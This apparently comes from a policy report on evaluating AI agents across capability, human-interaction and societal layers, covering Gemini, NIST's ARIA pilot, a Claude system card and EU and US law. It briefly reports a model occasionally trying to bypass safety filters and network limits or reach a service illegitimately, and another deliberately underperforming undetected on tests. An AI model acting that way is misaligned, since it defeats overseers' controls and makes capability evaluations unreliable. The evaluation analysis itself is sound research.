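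A company could satisfy all three conditions and still learn little. It might test whether its agent can hack a server, ask users how satisfied they are and estimate how much electricity the agent consumes. This would produce one result per layer, but the results would be unrelated. The evidence should therefore trace at least one harm through all three layers.

The main candidates include Google DeepMind's own tests, Anthropic's publications and a pilot that NIST, the US standards institute, ran under the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

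| Candidate | One version throughout? | Layers with evidence | Published judgement using all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini | Yes, for each model | Mainly capability | No |
| NIST's ARIA pilot | Yes | Capability, human interaction | A combined score but no verdict |
| Claude Opus 5 system card | Yes | Mainly capability | A verdict, mainly from capability tests |
| Anthropic's publications taken together | No | All three | No |
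| The software company's AI roll-out | No | Human interaction, systemic impact | No |

### How Google DeepMind tests Gemini

A few months after the three-layer proposal, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, described how Google DeepMind had evaluated its Gemini models. They focused on "early indicators of potential downstream harm", such as outputs that might later lead to harm. The company tested the largest model, Gemini Ultra, against rules it had written for the model on subjects including child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy and harassment.

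Much of this testing used benchmarks that software could grade, such as a multiple-choice test of social bias. The company also used software to imitate human raters, because there were too many outputs for people to rate. People took part in red teaming, where they changed their approach in response to Gemini's answers. The company limited their hours and let them opt out, since the work could expose them to harmful material. But their job was to find faults in the model, and nobody studied how the model affected them.

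Weidinger and colleagues divide the tests into two kinds by purpose. The team building a model uses development evaluations, which it may run regularly, to check how each version is doing. Assurance evaluations inform the decision to release the model. They use prompts that the development team can't see, so the team can't train or tune the model to do well on them.

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 99 percent of the development prompts but only 94 percent of equally difficult assurance prompts. The gap would suggest that the team had fixed particular prompts without fixing the underlying problem. Using separate tests for development and assurance is therefore better than using one test for both, but it is a separate matter from the three layers because it concerns who holds the test and what the result is for. A company could keep every prompt secret from its developers without learning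 anything about users.

Senior staff on Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council met before Gemini's first release to learn how to interpret the assurance results. A council like this is the right kind of body to weigh evidence from all three layers. The 2024 account describes the process but not the council's reasoning about Gemini, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the council gave to anything beyond the model's outputs.

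Weidinger and colleagues were well aware of the gap. They ask whether a user would believe false information from a model or notice the mistake. They say the company was adding studies of people to its methods and also needed ways to measure social, economic and environmental effects. They connect the difficulty to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people understand a technology's effects best after it has spread, when it is much harder to change.

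Google DeepMind's record can also reasonably be defended. It is consistent with its researchers' 2023 proposal, which gave developers the main responsibility for the capability layer and left much of the rest to others. The proposal's weakness is that it makes nobody clearly responsible for combining the results.

The company probably has some internal evidence about users. According to the 2024 account, product teams release features gradually, give trusted testers early access and monitor feedback. An agent built on Gemini would presumably go through the same process, but a model card doesn't have to include what the product team learned.

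### What the Gemini model cards add

Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, with each Gemini model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists some safety results from the development phase and notes that they come from automated tests, "not human evaluation or red teaming". The scores are changes in performance, in percentage points, so an improvement of two points could mean a rise from 97 to 99 percent, which would make failures rare, or from 60 to 62 percent, which would not.

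The 3.1 Pro card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the approach behind these tests, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers them to the one for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This avoids repetition but makes it harder to tell which evidence applies to which version.

Companies can also publish a model card after they release the model. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A spokesperson said the model had gone through development and assurance evaluations and that a report was "forthcoming". At that point, the spokesperson's statement was the only public evidence that the tests had taken place.

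Google DeepMind probably came closest to applying its whole framework in its 2026 research on manipulation, which covers the capability and human interaction layers for a single harm. To cover the third layer, researchers would have to study what happens when the kind of model tested talks to millions of people. They could look for changes in voting, investment or demand for a treatment, for example.

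### NIST's ARIA pilot

ARIA also has three parts, but they don't correspond exactly to the three layers. In model testing, an evaluator gives the system a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the system break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then answer questions about it.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to handle one or more of three harmless tasks that each stood in for something more serious. The first was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The second was to plan meals around a user's dietary needs, which represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias. The third was to plan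 a trip, which tested whether the system would confidently state falsehoods.

The full NIST (2025) report includes the test materials. One scripted prompt was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. The red-teaming instructions suggested getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a meal or trip of their own, then rated how far they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. These ratings are evidence about people, but they record only what the testers intended to do.

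Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations in total. NIST converted their annotations and the questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It then took averages or medians within each kind of testing and used the highest of the three results as the overall score. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and presents scores for three combinations of application and task.

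| Kind of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The three kinds of testing gave usefully different results. The TV guide did worst with ordinary users, who gave it the best possible score for not revealing spoilers but only a middling one for being helpful, complete and satisfying. Testing only for spoilers would have missed their dissatisfaction.

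The meal planner did much worse on the script than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have overlooked problems that annotators spotted, that the application may have struggled with single automated prompts, or that the script may have been unlike real meal planning. The first explanation would be worrying and the last reassuring, but the scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

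Taking the worst result prevents a good score on one kind of test from offsetting a bad score on another. A simple average would have given the meal planner an overall score of 4.16 instead of 6.30. DeepMind's proposal had no rule for combining layers, so ARIA goes further in this respect.

But the worst of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and small samples produce the noisiest scores. The meal planner's high score came from a small sample. Greenberg and colleagues had not yet worked out how to account for this uncertainty, so they did not rank the applications.

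The annotators are another source of uncertainty. In the annotations NIST calls "non-calibrated", 29 percent of the definite answers recorded a broken rule, compared with 18 percent in the calibrated set. The two sets may cover different conversations, but annotators were also unable to decide in 111 cases. Deciding whether a chatbot revealed a plot twist should be easier than deciding whether a user has become too dependent on an agent.

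### Why ARIA's levels are not DeepMind's layers

ARIA's three levels are kinds of test, while DeepMind's layers are defined by what the evaluator studies. Two of ARIA's levels, scripted prompts and red teaming, mostly produce evidence about capability. The other, field testing, belongs to DeepMind's human interaction layer. None of the three levels covers systemic impact.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to begin with risks that researchers could observe directly as people used a system, and possibly expand later to wider effects, such as those on the workforce.

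NIST also chose not to judge whether a system's results are acceptable. Schwartz and colleagues explain that it does not set thresholds for others, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification. The overall score combines the evidence, but someone else must decide whether 6.30 is too high for a meal planner. ARIA therefore meets the first condition, covers two of the three layers and about half meets the third condition.

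The NIST pilot was also small. NIST had expected a "large number of human interactions in field testing", but the results draw on the views of only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. NIST said in a 2024 Q&A that the first activities would include AI agents, but the instructions to field testers describe every application as a chatbot. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about systems that act on a user's behalf.

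Some related work may never have been published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers at an ARIA red-teaming event in October 2024 found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The results were reportedly held back for political reasons. If so, the government had useful evidence that buyers and users of those systems could not see.

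ARIA still exists, but its emphasis seems to have moved from running evaluations to helping others run them. In March, NIST (2026) listed it among current projects and said its purpose was to give organisations resources for evaluating their own systems. In September, NIST published a planning manual for "ARIA-style" evaluations. ARIA's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists materials for the 0.1 pilot but none for a later round.

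NIST (2026) has launched a separate programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. This should reduce contamination, as assurance evaluations do, but it is capability testing. A hospital or school that wants evidence about its own users can follow the ARIA manual, though it will have to find participants and pay for the study on its own.

### Classifying the tests in the Claude Opus 5 system card

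System cards are the most detailed evaluations that developers publish about a single model. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. We can see how far it goes beyond the capability layer by checking, for each agent-related test, whether the testers studied human participants and whether they measured an effect on anyone beyond the user.

Going by the card's headings and summary, and counting each heading as one test, there are 36 agent-related tests. For 32 of them, the answer to both questions appears to be no:

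- six tests of malicious use or prompt injection;
- six tests of hacking ability;
- two tests of whether the model can evade safeguards;
- 18 tests of ordinary work, such as coding, web search and legal tasks.

Someone else might count a few more or a few fewer, since the boundary of "agent-related" is vague.

Some of these tests concern serious harms to society, such as whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic found that a version without safeguards was well below the ability needed to run one alone, and that the finished model refused. These results are important to know before a release, but they show what the model can and will do, not how it affects anyone's political opinions.

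The other four are harder to classify. The last row of the table shows a type of study that the card discusses but does not list among its tests.

| Hard case | Human participants? | Effect beyond the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by outsiders | At most as attackers | No |
| Informal reports from pilot use | Yes, loosely | No |
| Monitoring of internal use | No, only the model's actions | Possibly |
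| Internal measures of faster AI research | Possibly | Yes, within one company |
| Trials of help to novices | Yes | No |

Monitoring of internal use found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. This evidence is more informative than a simulation because it comes from real work. An attempt to access someone else's service could also affect a third party, but the figure counts attempts, not their consequences, so it is still mainly evidence about the model.

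The measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research are the best candidate for systemic evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cause the "dramatic" acceleration that its safety policy treats as a threshold. This conclusion is about an organisation as well as a model. But few companies employ hundreds of people to build AI, so the result may not apply to other organisations, such as banks.

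If we count every doubtful case in the card's favour, three of the 36 tests involved people and two measured an effect beyond the user. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5 therefore rests overwhelmingly on evidence about the model, though the counts don't measure how the company divided its effort.

### Trials of whether a model helps novices do dangerous work

Uplift trials, which test how much a model helps novices, involve human participants but aim to predict harm to the public. Researchers typically give some novices access to a model while others use ordinary resources such as a search engine. They then compare how well the two groups do on a safe substitute for a dangerous task, such as planning laboratory work with a harmless microbe.

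Suppose 10 percent of the comparison group and 25 percent of the group with the model complete the task, so the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial provides evidence at the human interaction layer, because the result depends on how well novices can ask questions and follow advice. It provides no direct evidence at the systemic layer. To estimate the risk to the public, evaluators would also need to know how many people want to cause such harm, whether they could get the materials and how likely the police are to stop them.

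Anthropic uses uplift trials for some models but says it may omit them for models that don't advance the frontier of capability, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. The headings for biological testing in the Opus 5 card refer only to automated evaluations.

Skipping an expensive trial for a weaker model is sensible, but it assumes that a model's help to novices rises and falls with its scores on automated tests. Two models might answer biology questions equally well while one is much better at identifying what a beginner has misunderstood. Occasional trials of models behind the frontier would test this assumption.

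Methods for these trials are still developing. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on a draft about them.

### Do separate publications add up to one evaluation?

Anthropic has published evidence at all three layers. Its system cards cover its models, its studies of Claude Code cover how people supervise an agent, and its Economic Index covers work. Someone could argue that this is enough, because scientists rarely put everything they know about a subject into one paper and readers can combine the results.

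Combining them is harder than it sounds. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index came out before Opus 5, so it can't show how people use that model. The studies also measure different things. Suppose an agent starts to do something harmful in one of every 10,000 sessions. Users who review its actions stop half of these cases, and users who let it run without approval stop none. If 20 percent of sessions run without approval, as Anthropic found among new users of Claude Code, the share of harmful cases that get through is:

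- 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

That comes to six harmful sessions in every 100,000. If 40 percent of sessions run without approval, roughly the figure for experienced users, it comes to seven. A system card could supply the rate of harmful actions, and usage records supply the share of sessions without approval. Neither contains the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop, which the company would have to measure in a study with people. Someone writing a joint evaluation would notice that this number was missing, but someone writing one of the separate reports would have no particular reason to.

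Separate publications are therefore better described as the materials for a layered evaluation. They complete the measuring but leave out the judging.

Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports that cover all of its current models, and each new system card explains how the latest model changes the overall assessment. According to Anthropic, the reports describe how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. They cover catastrophic risk, but a company could use the same format for over-reliance or the effects of agents on entry-level jobs. It would update the evidence about users and markets when new studies came out, and explain at each release why the old evidence still applied.

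### Medicine, education and government

If any AI system has been evaluated at all three layers, the most likely candidate may be a narrow one used in a single organisation. A hospital, school or government office can keep one version in use for months, observe its own staff and record what happens to people who never use the system.

The university tutor whose conversations Venkatesh scored came close to being evaluated at all three layers. The tutor ran on one model throughout the course, and researchers could examine its replies and the students' exam results. But nobody measured wider effects, such as whether teachers changed their assignments or students stopped helping one another.

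The software company's roll-out, by contrast, produced evidence about the developers and their company, but the developers used many models during the study, and nobody tested any one system from beginning to end.

Medicine seems the most promising field, because hospitals already keep records of what happens to patients. A hospital that buys an agent to book follow-up appointments from doctors' notes could first run it on 1,000 old notes and count the wrong bookings. It could then plant a few errors and see whether clerks catch them. Finally, it could compare waiting times for all its patients with those at a similar hospital, in case the agent fills urgent slots too early and leaves none for people who fall ill later in the week.

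None of this requires the resources of a large AI company. If the hospital's board then published its reasons for keeping or dropping the agent, the project would meet all three conditions. Some hospital may already have done this work without publishing the results, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

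## Can evidence about people and society guide a release decision?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. A six-month study of Astra's users that began on the release date would have ended in March 2027, too late to inform the decision to release Astra or the decision to replace it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

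This is a fast version of David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to say what needs changing. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, 1980, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies have invested in the technology, and their customers have arranged their work around it.

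Developers can update software after release, which should make it an easier case, and Weidinger and colleagues accepted in 2023 that this softens the dilemma somewhat. But although a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, the software company that rebuilt its code review around automated reviewers can't replace the human reviewers it no longer has that quickly, whichever model it uses. People's dependence on agents therefore carries over from one model to the next, even though knowledge about a particular model goes out of date within months.

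The dilemma is worse for some harms than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that a new technology is manageable if it does harm in a familiar way. An engineer can predict much of the pollution from a new engine because the chemistry of combustion hasn't changed. Regulators have also done well with aviation, where nobody can foresee every failure but a few competent organisations run the system and have built in several layers of protection.

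They have struggled when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, drivers whose cars use less fuel tend to drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hard to regulate because the name covers so many different things.

Agents can cause harm through familiar errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, and through wider effects, such as changes in hiring. Their effect on hiring depends on how employers and applicants respond, so evidence about it from before release will always be weak.

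### The case for relying on capability tests

The best argument for basing a release decision on capability tests is that they can rule out some dangers whatever the context. If a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack even with good tools, plenty of time and an expert to guide it, no user will be able to make it do so. Studies of people and markets can't rule out dangers this way, because the next user or market may be different.

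The argument depends on how hard the evaluator tried. OpenAI advises evaluators to treat a model's score as a lower bound on what it can do if the score is still rising as the model's budget grows. A low success rate may not be reassuring. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts and each costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. The model might also underperform on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did without detection when researchers told it to. Someone may later build better tools for the same model, so a developer needs a margin between what the model can do now and what would be dangerous.

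Even a perfect test of this kind covers only the harms that require ability. Over-reliance often does damage because the agent lacks an ability that its user thinks it has. A low score doesn't rule out this harm, since a weaker agent makes more mistakes for its users to miss. As models improve, developers will also be able to rule out fewer dangers by showing that a model can't cause them. They will then have to show that their safeguards work, which depends partly on what users and attackers do.

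Task tests are also fast. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, discussed below, suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations of serious risks. A developer can run an agent through many thousands of tasks in that time. This is a good reason not to wait for a ten-month workplace study, but a weaker reason to skip all research with people. The experiment in which 36 programmers looked for defects in an agent's code used short sessions, and a prepared team could probably run a similar one in four weeks.

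Finally, the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use. Weidinger and colleagues agree, and say that testing a few imagined uses can't replace studying real ones. But the designers of capability tests have the same difficulty, and the argument is much weaker for a finished product. A company that sells a coding agent knows that its customers will be reviewing code, so it can test whether they catch the agent's mistakes.

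### What other evidence can arrive in time?

Weidinger and colleagues responded to the dilemma in 2024 by recommending tests at several points in a model's life. A developer doesn't need all the evidence on the day of release if it can start with what it knows about earlier models, release the new one gradually and withdraw it if necessary.

Studies of earlier models can show whether a new study is worth the delay. Suppose a new shopping agent gets 2 percent of orders wrong, and users of earlier agents caught between 25 and 75 percent of such mistakes. If the same range applies, between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of orders will end in a wrong delivery. The right decision then depends on the highest rate that the company is willing to accept:

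- if the limit is 2 percent, the agent passes even if users are careless;
- if the limit is 0.4 percent, it fails even if they are careful;
- if the limit is 1 percent, the result depends on the users, and the company should study them before it decides.

The new agent's mistakes may be more convincing than those of earlier agents, which would put the catch rate outside the old range. Repeating the earlier study on a small scale would help check this. Collingridge would probably have approved, since he thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the new technology.

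A pilot or staged release limits the damage from harms that nobody predicted. If an agent seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month, a one-month pilot with 30,000 people would harm three on average and has a 95 percent chance of harming at least one. An immediate release to a million people would harm about 100 in the same month. The pilot helps only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the agent, which is easier when a user loses a payment than when they lose a skill. It also can't reveal effects that appear only when most people have an agent, such as job applicants losing the advantage that an agent gave them.

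Releasing a product on incomplete evidence is less risky if the developer can withdraw it. A developer can't recall a model once the public has downloaded its parameters, so an open release needs much better evidence beforehand. Withdrawal can also be expensive for customers. Collingridge advised favoring technologies whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply, and keeping alternatives available. A hospital could do this by paying for its clerks to practice booking appointments without the agent. The clerks would seldom need the practice, but the hospital could stop using the agent at a day's notice.

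Competition makes this harder. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge saw competition between firms or countries as an obstacle to changing course, because competitors all concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring others. A developer that spends two months on a pilot may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies are more likely to run pilots if a rule requires all of them to.

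A bad result on a capability test is often reason enough to hold a model back. A good result can justify a wide release when the main harms are familiar and the test environment is realistic. When the main risk is that people will stop checking an agent's work, a good result justifies a limited release accompanied by a study. For effects on whole markets, no evidence gathered before release will be strong, so the decision should depend mainly on how quickly anyone could detect and reverse the harm.

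### Who should collect the evidence?

Weidinger and colleagues divide the work according to who is best placed to do it.

| Who | Main layer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Capability | They know the system best and control how it is built |
| Application developers | Human interaction | They design the product and can see how people use it |
| Governments, civic groups and other third parties | Systemic impact | They know fields such as finance or public health, and may have public data |

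These are the main responsibilities, and the work overlaps. For example, an application developer that retrains a model for its own product should test how the retraining changed the model, and independent auditors should also test capabilities.

With agents, one company often fills the first two roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models, sells Claude Code and holds records of how people use it. Weidinger and colleagues anticipated this and said such a company may be responsible for evaluation at both layers. The company can't reasonably leave the study of users to somebody else, but its commercial interest in the results is a reason to involve outsiders. Weidinger and colleagues want a system's evaluators to be separate from its developers.

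The division works less well at the systemic layer, because the third parties often lack the data they need. The payroll study of young workers, for example, could not identify which employers had adopted agents. A national statistics office could confidentially link payrolls to AI companies' customer records, but it would need the companies' cooperation or a legal power to demand the data.

The opposite problem arises when a small travel company builds a booking agent on a rented model. The company is best placed to study its customers, but it may be unable to pay for a good study, and the developer may replace the model soon after. It would make more sense for the model's developer to study how people supervise booking agents in general and share the results with every company that builds one. Each company could then check the few points where its product differs. The 2023 division is based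 on who could do the work well and does not settle who would pay for it.

### When the layers disagree

Suppose everyone involved completes their share of the evaluation and the results conflict. For example, imagine an agent that books medical appointments. It passes its capability tests because it nearly always books what the user wants and takes no unauthorised action. It also watches for cancellations day and night and books openings within seconds.

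A trial in one region finds that the agent's 10,000 users wait four days less for an appointment than before. The 30,000 patients who book by telephone wait one day longer, because the agent reaches the cancelled appointments first. The users save 40,000 days in total and the other patients lose 30,000. The net gain is 10,000 days, because the agent fills some appointments that would have gone unused.

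The 2023 proposal doesn't include a rule for combining these results, and several reasonable rules give different answers.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's waiting time | 40,000 days saved, 30,000 lost | Release |
| Count each day lost by a telephone patient as 1.5 days | 40,000 saved, 45,000 lost | Don't release |
| Let no group wait longer than before | Telephone patients wait one day longer | Don't release |
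| Let no group wait more than two days longer | Telephone patients wait one day longer | Release |

The extra weight in the second rule might be justified, because people who book by telephone may be older or more seriously ill. Any weight above about 1.33 would reverse the decision. Better measurements of waiting times couldn't show which weight is right, or whether a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another.

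The developer shouldn't make this choice alone. The benefits go to its customers, who can stop using the agent if they dislike it. The telephone patients never agreed to the arrangement and have no easy way out of it. Weidinger and colleagues would leave such choices to a legitimate process and let people revise the decision later. But they don't say who should convene the process or who should decide if the participants disagree.

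Collingridge's work has a similar gap. He thought learning by trial and error required "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". A veto would protect the telephone patients, but it could also block an agent that saved thousands of people weeks of waiting and took a few minutes of other people's time. Genus and Stirling point out that he also didn't explain how to decide in advance who counts as affected, or how to make sure those people have any real influence.

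Existing institutions could handle much of the release decision for a product with a single purpose. The regional health authority could consult patients, including some who would never use the agent, and then set a limit on any increase in waiting time for telephone patients. It should do this before the trial, because afterwards each side could argue for whichever limit gave the result it wanted. The developer and the clinics would supply the measurements, and the authority would have the power to end the trial.

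Besides approving or refusing release, the authority could, for example, reserve some cancelled appointments for people who telephone. Finding such changes may be the most practical use of evidence about non-users, since a trial that shows how they lose out often suggests how to change the product.

No single authority could do this for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. It seems more sensible to set limits on dangerous capabilities for the model as a whole, and separate limits on harm to non-users for each important use. A hospital regulator and a financial regulator could then reach different conclusions about agents built on the same model.

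### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. *Article 55* of the law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to identify and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must also assess the risks that may come from a model's use, but the article doesn't specifically require a study of users.

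Developers may follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of this code lists surveys, interviews with members of the public and community consultations only as examples of ways to gather information, and uplift trials as one example of a model evaluation. A developer could therefore probably follow the code without running an experiment with users. The chapter does require monitoring after release, including in the developer's own products, and user feedback is one suggested method.

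Decisions under the code depend mainly on capabilities. Developers must define levels of risk by what a model can do, although they may add other measures, such as estimates of how likely harm is. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk to accept but must set their criteria in advance. This prevents a company from relaxing its standard just before a release, but it gives the people who bear the risk no say. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model, withdraw it or take other steps to reduce the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model.

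Evidence about particular groups of people fits more naturally under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. These rules require risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed many of them. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the compliance deadline for the main group of high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original demands excessive and argues that the changes mostly bought the EU more time. Because of the delay, developers may sell agents for these uses for another year before they have to meet the requirements.

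The American state laws focus on severe risks from the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of these duties includes studying users or effects on society. Incident reports may reveal a sudden disaster but are a poor way to detect a gradual loss of skills or a slow fall in hiring.

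Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. If the company never promised to study its users, a clean audit won't show whether those users catch the agent's mistakes.
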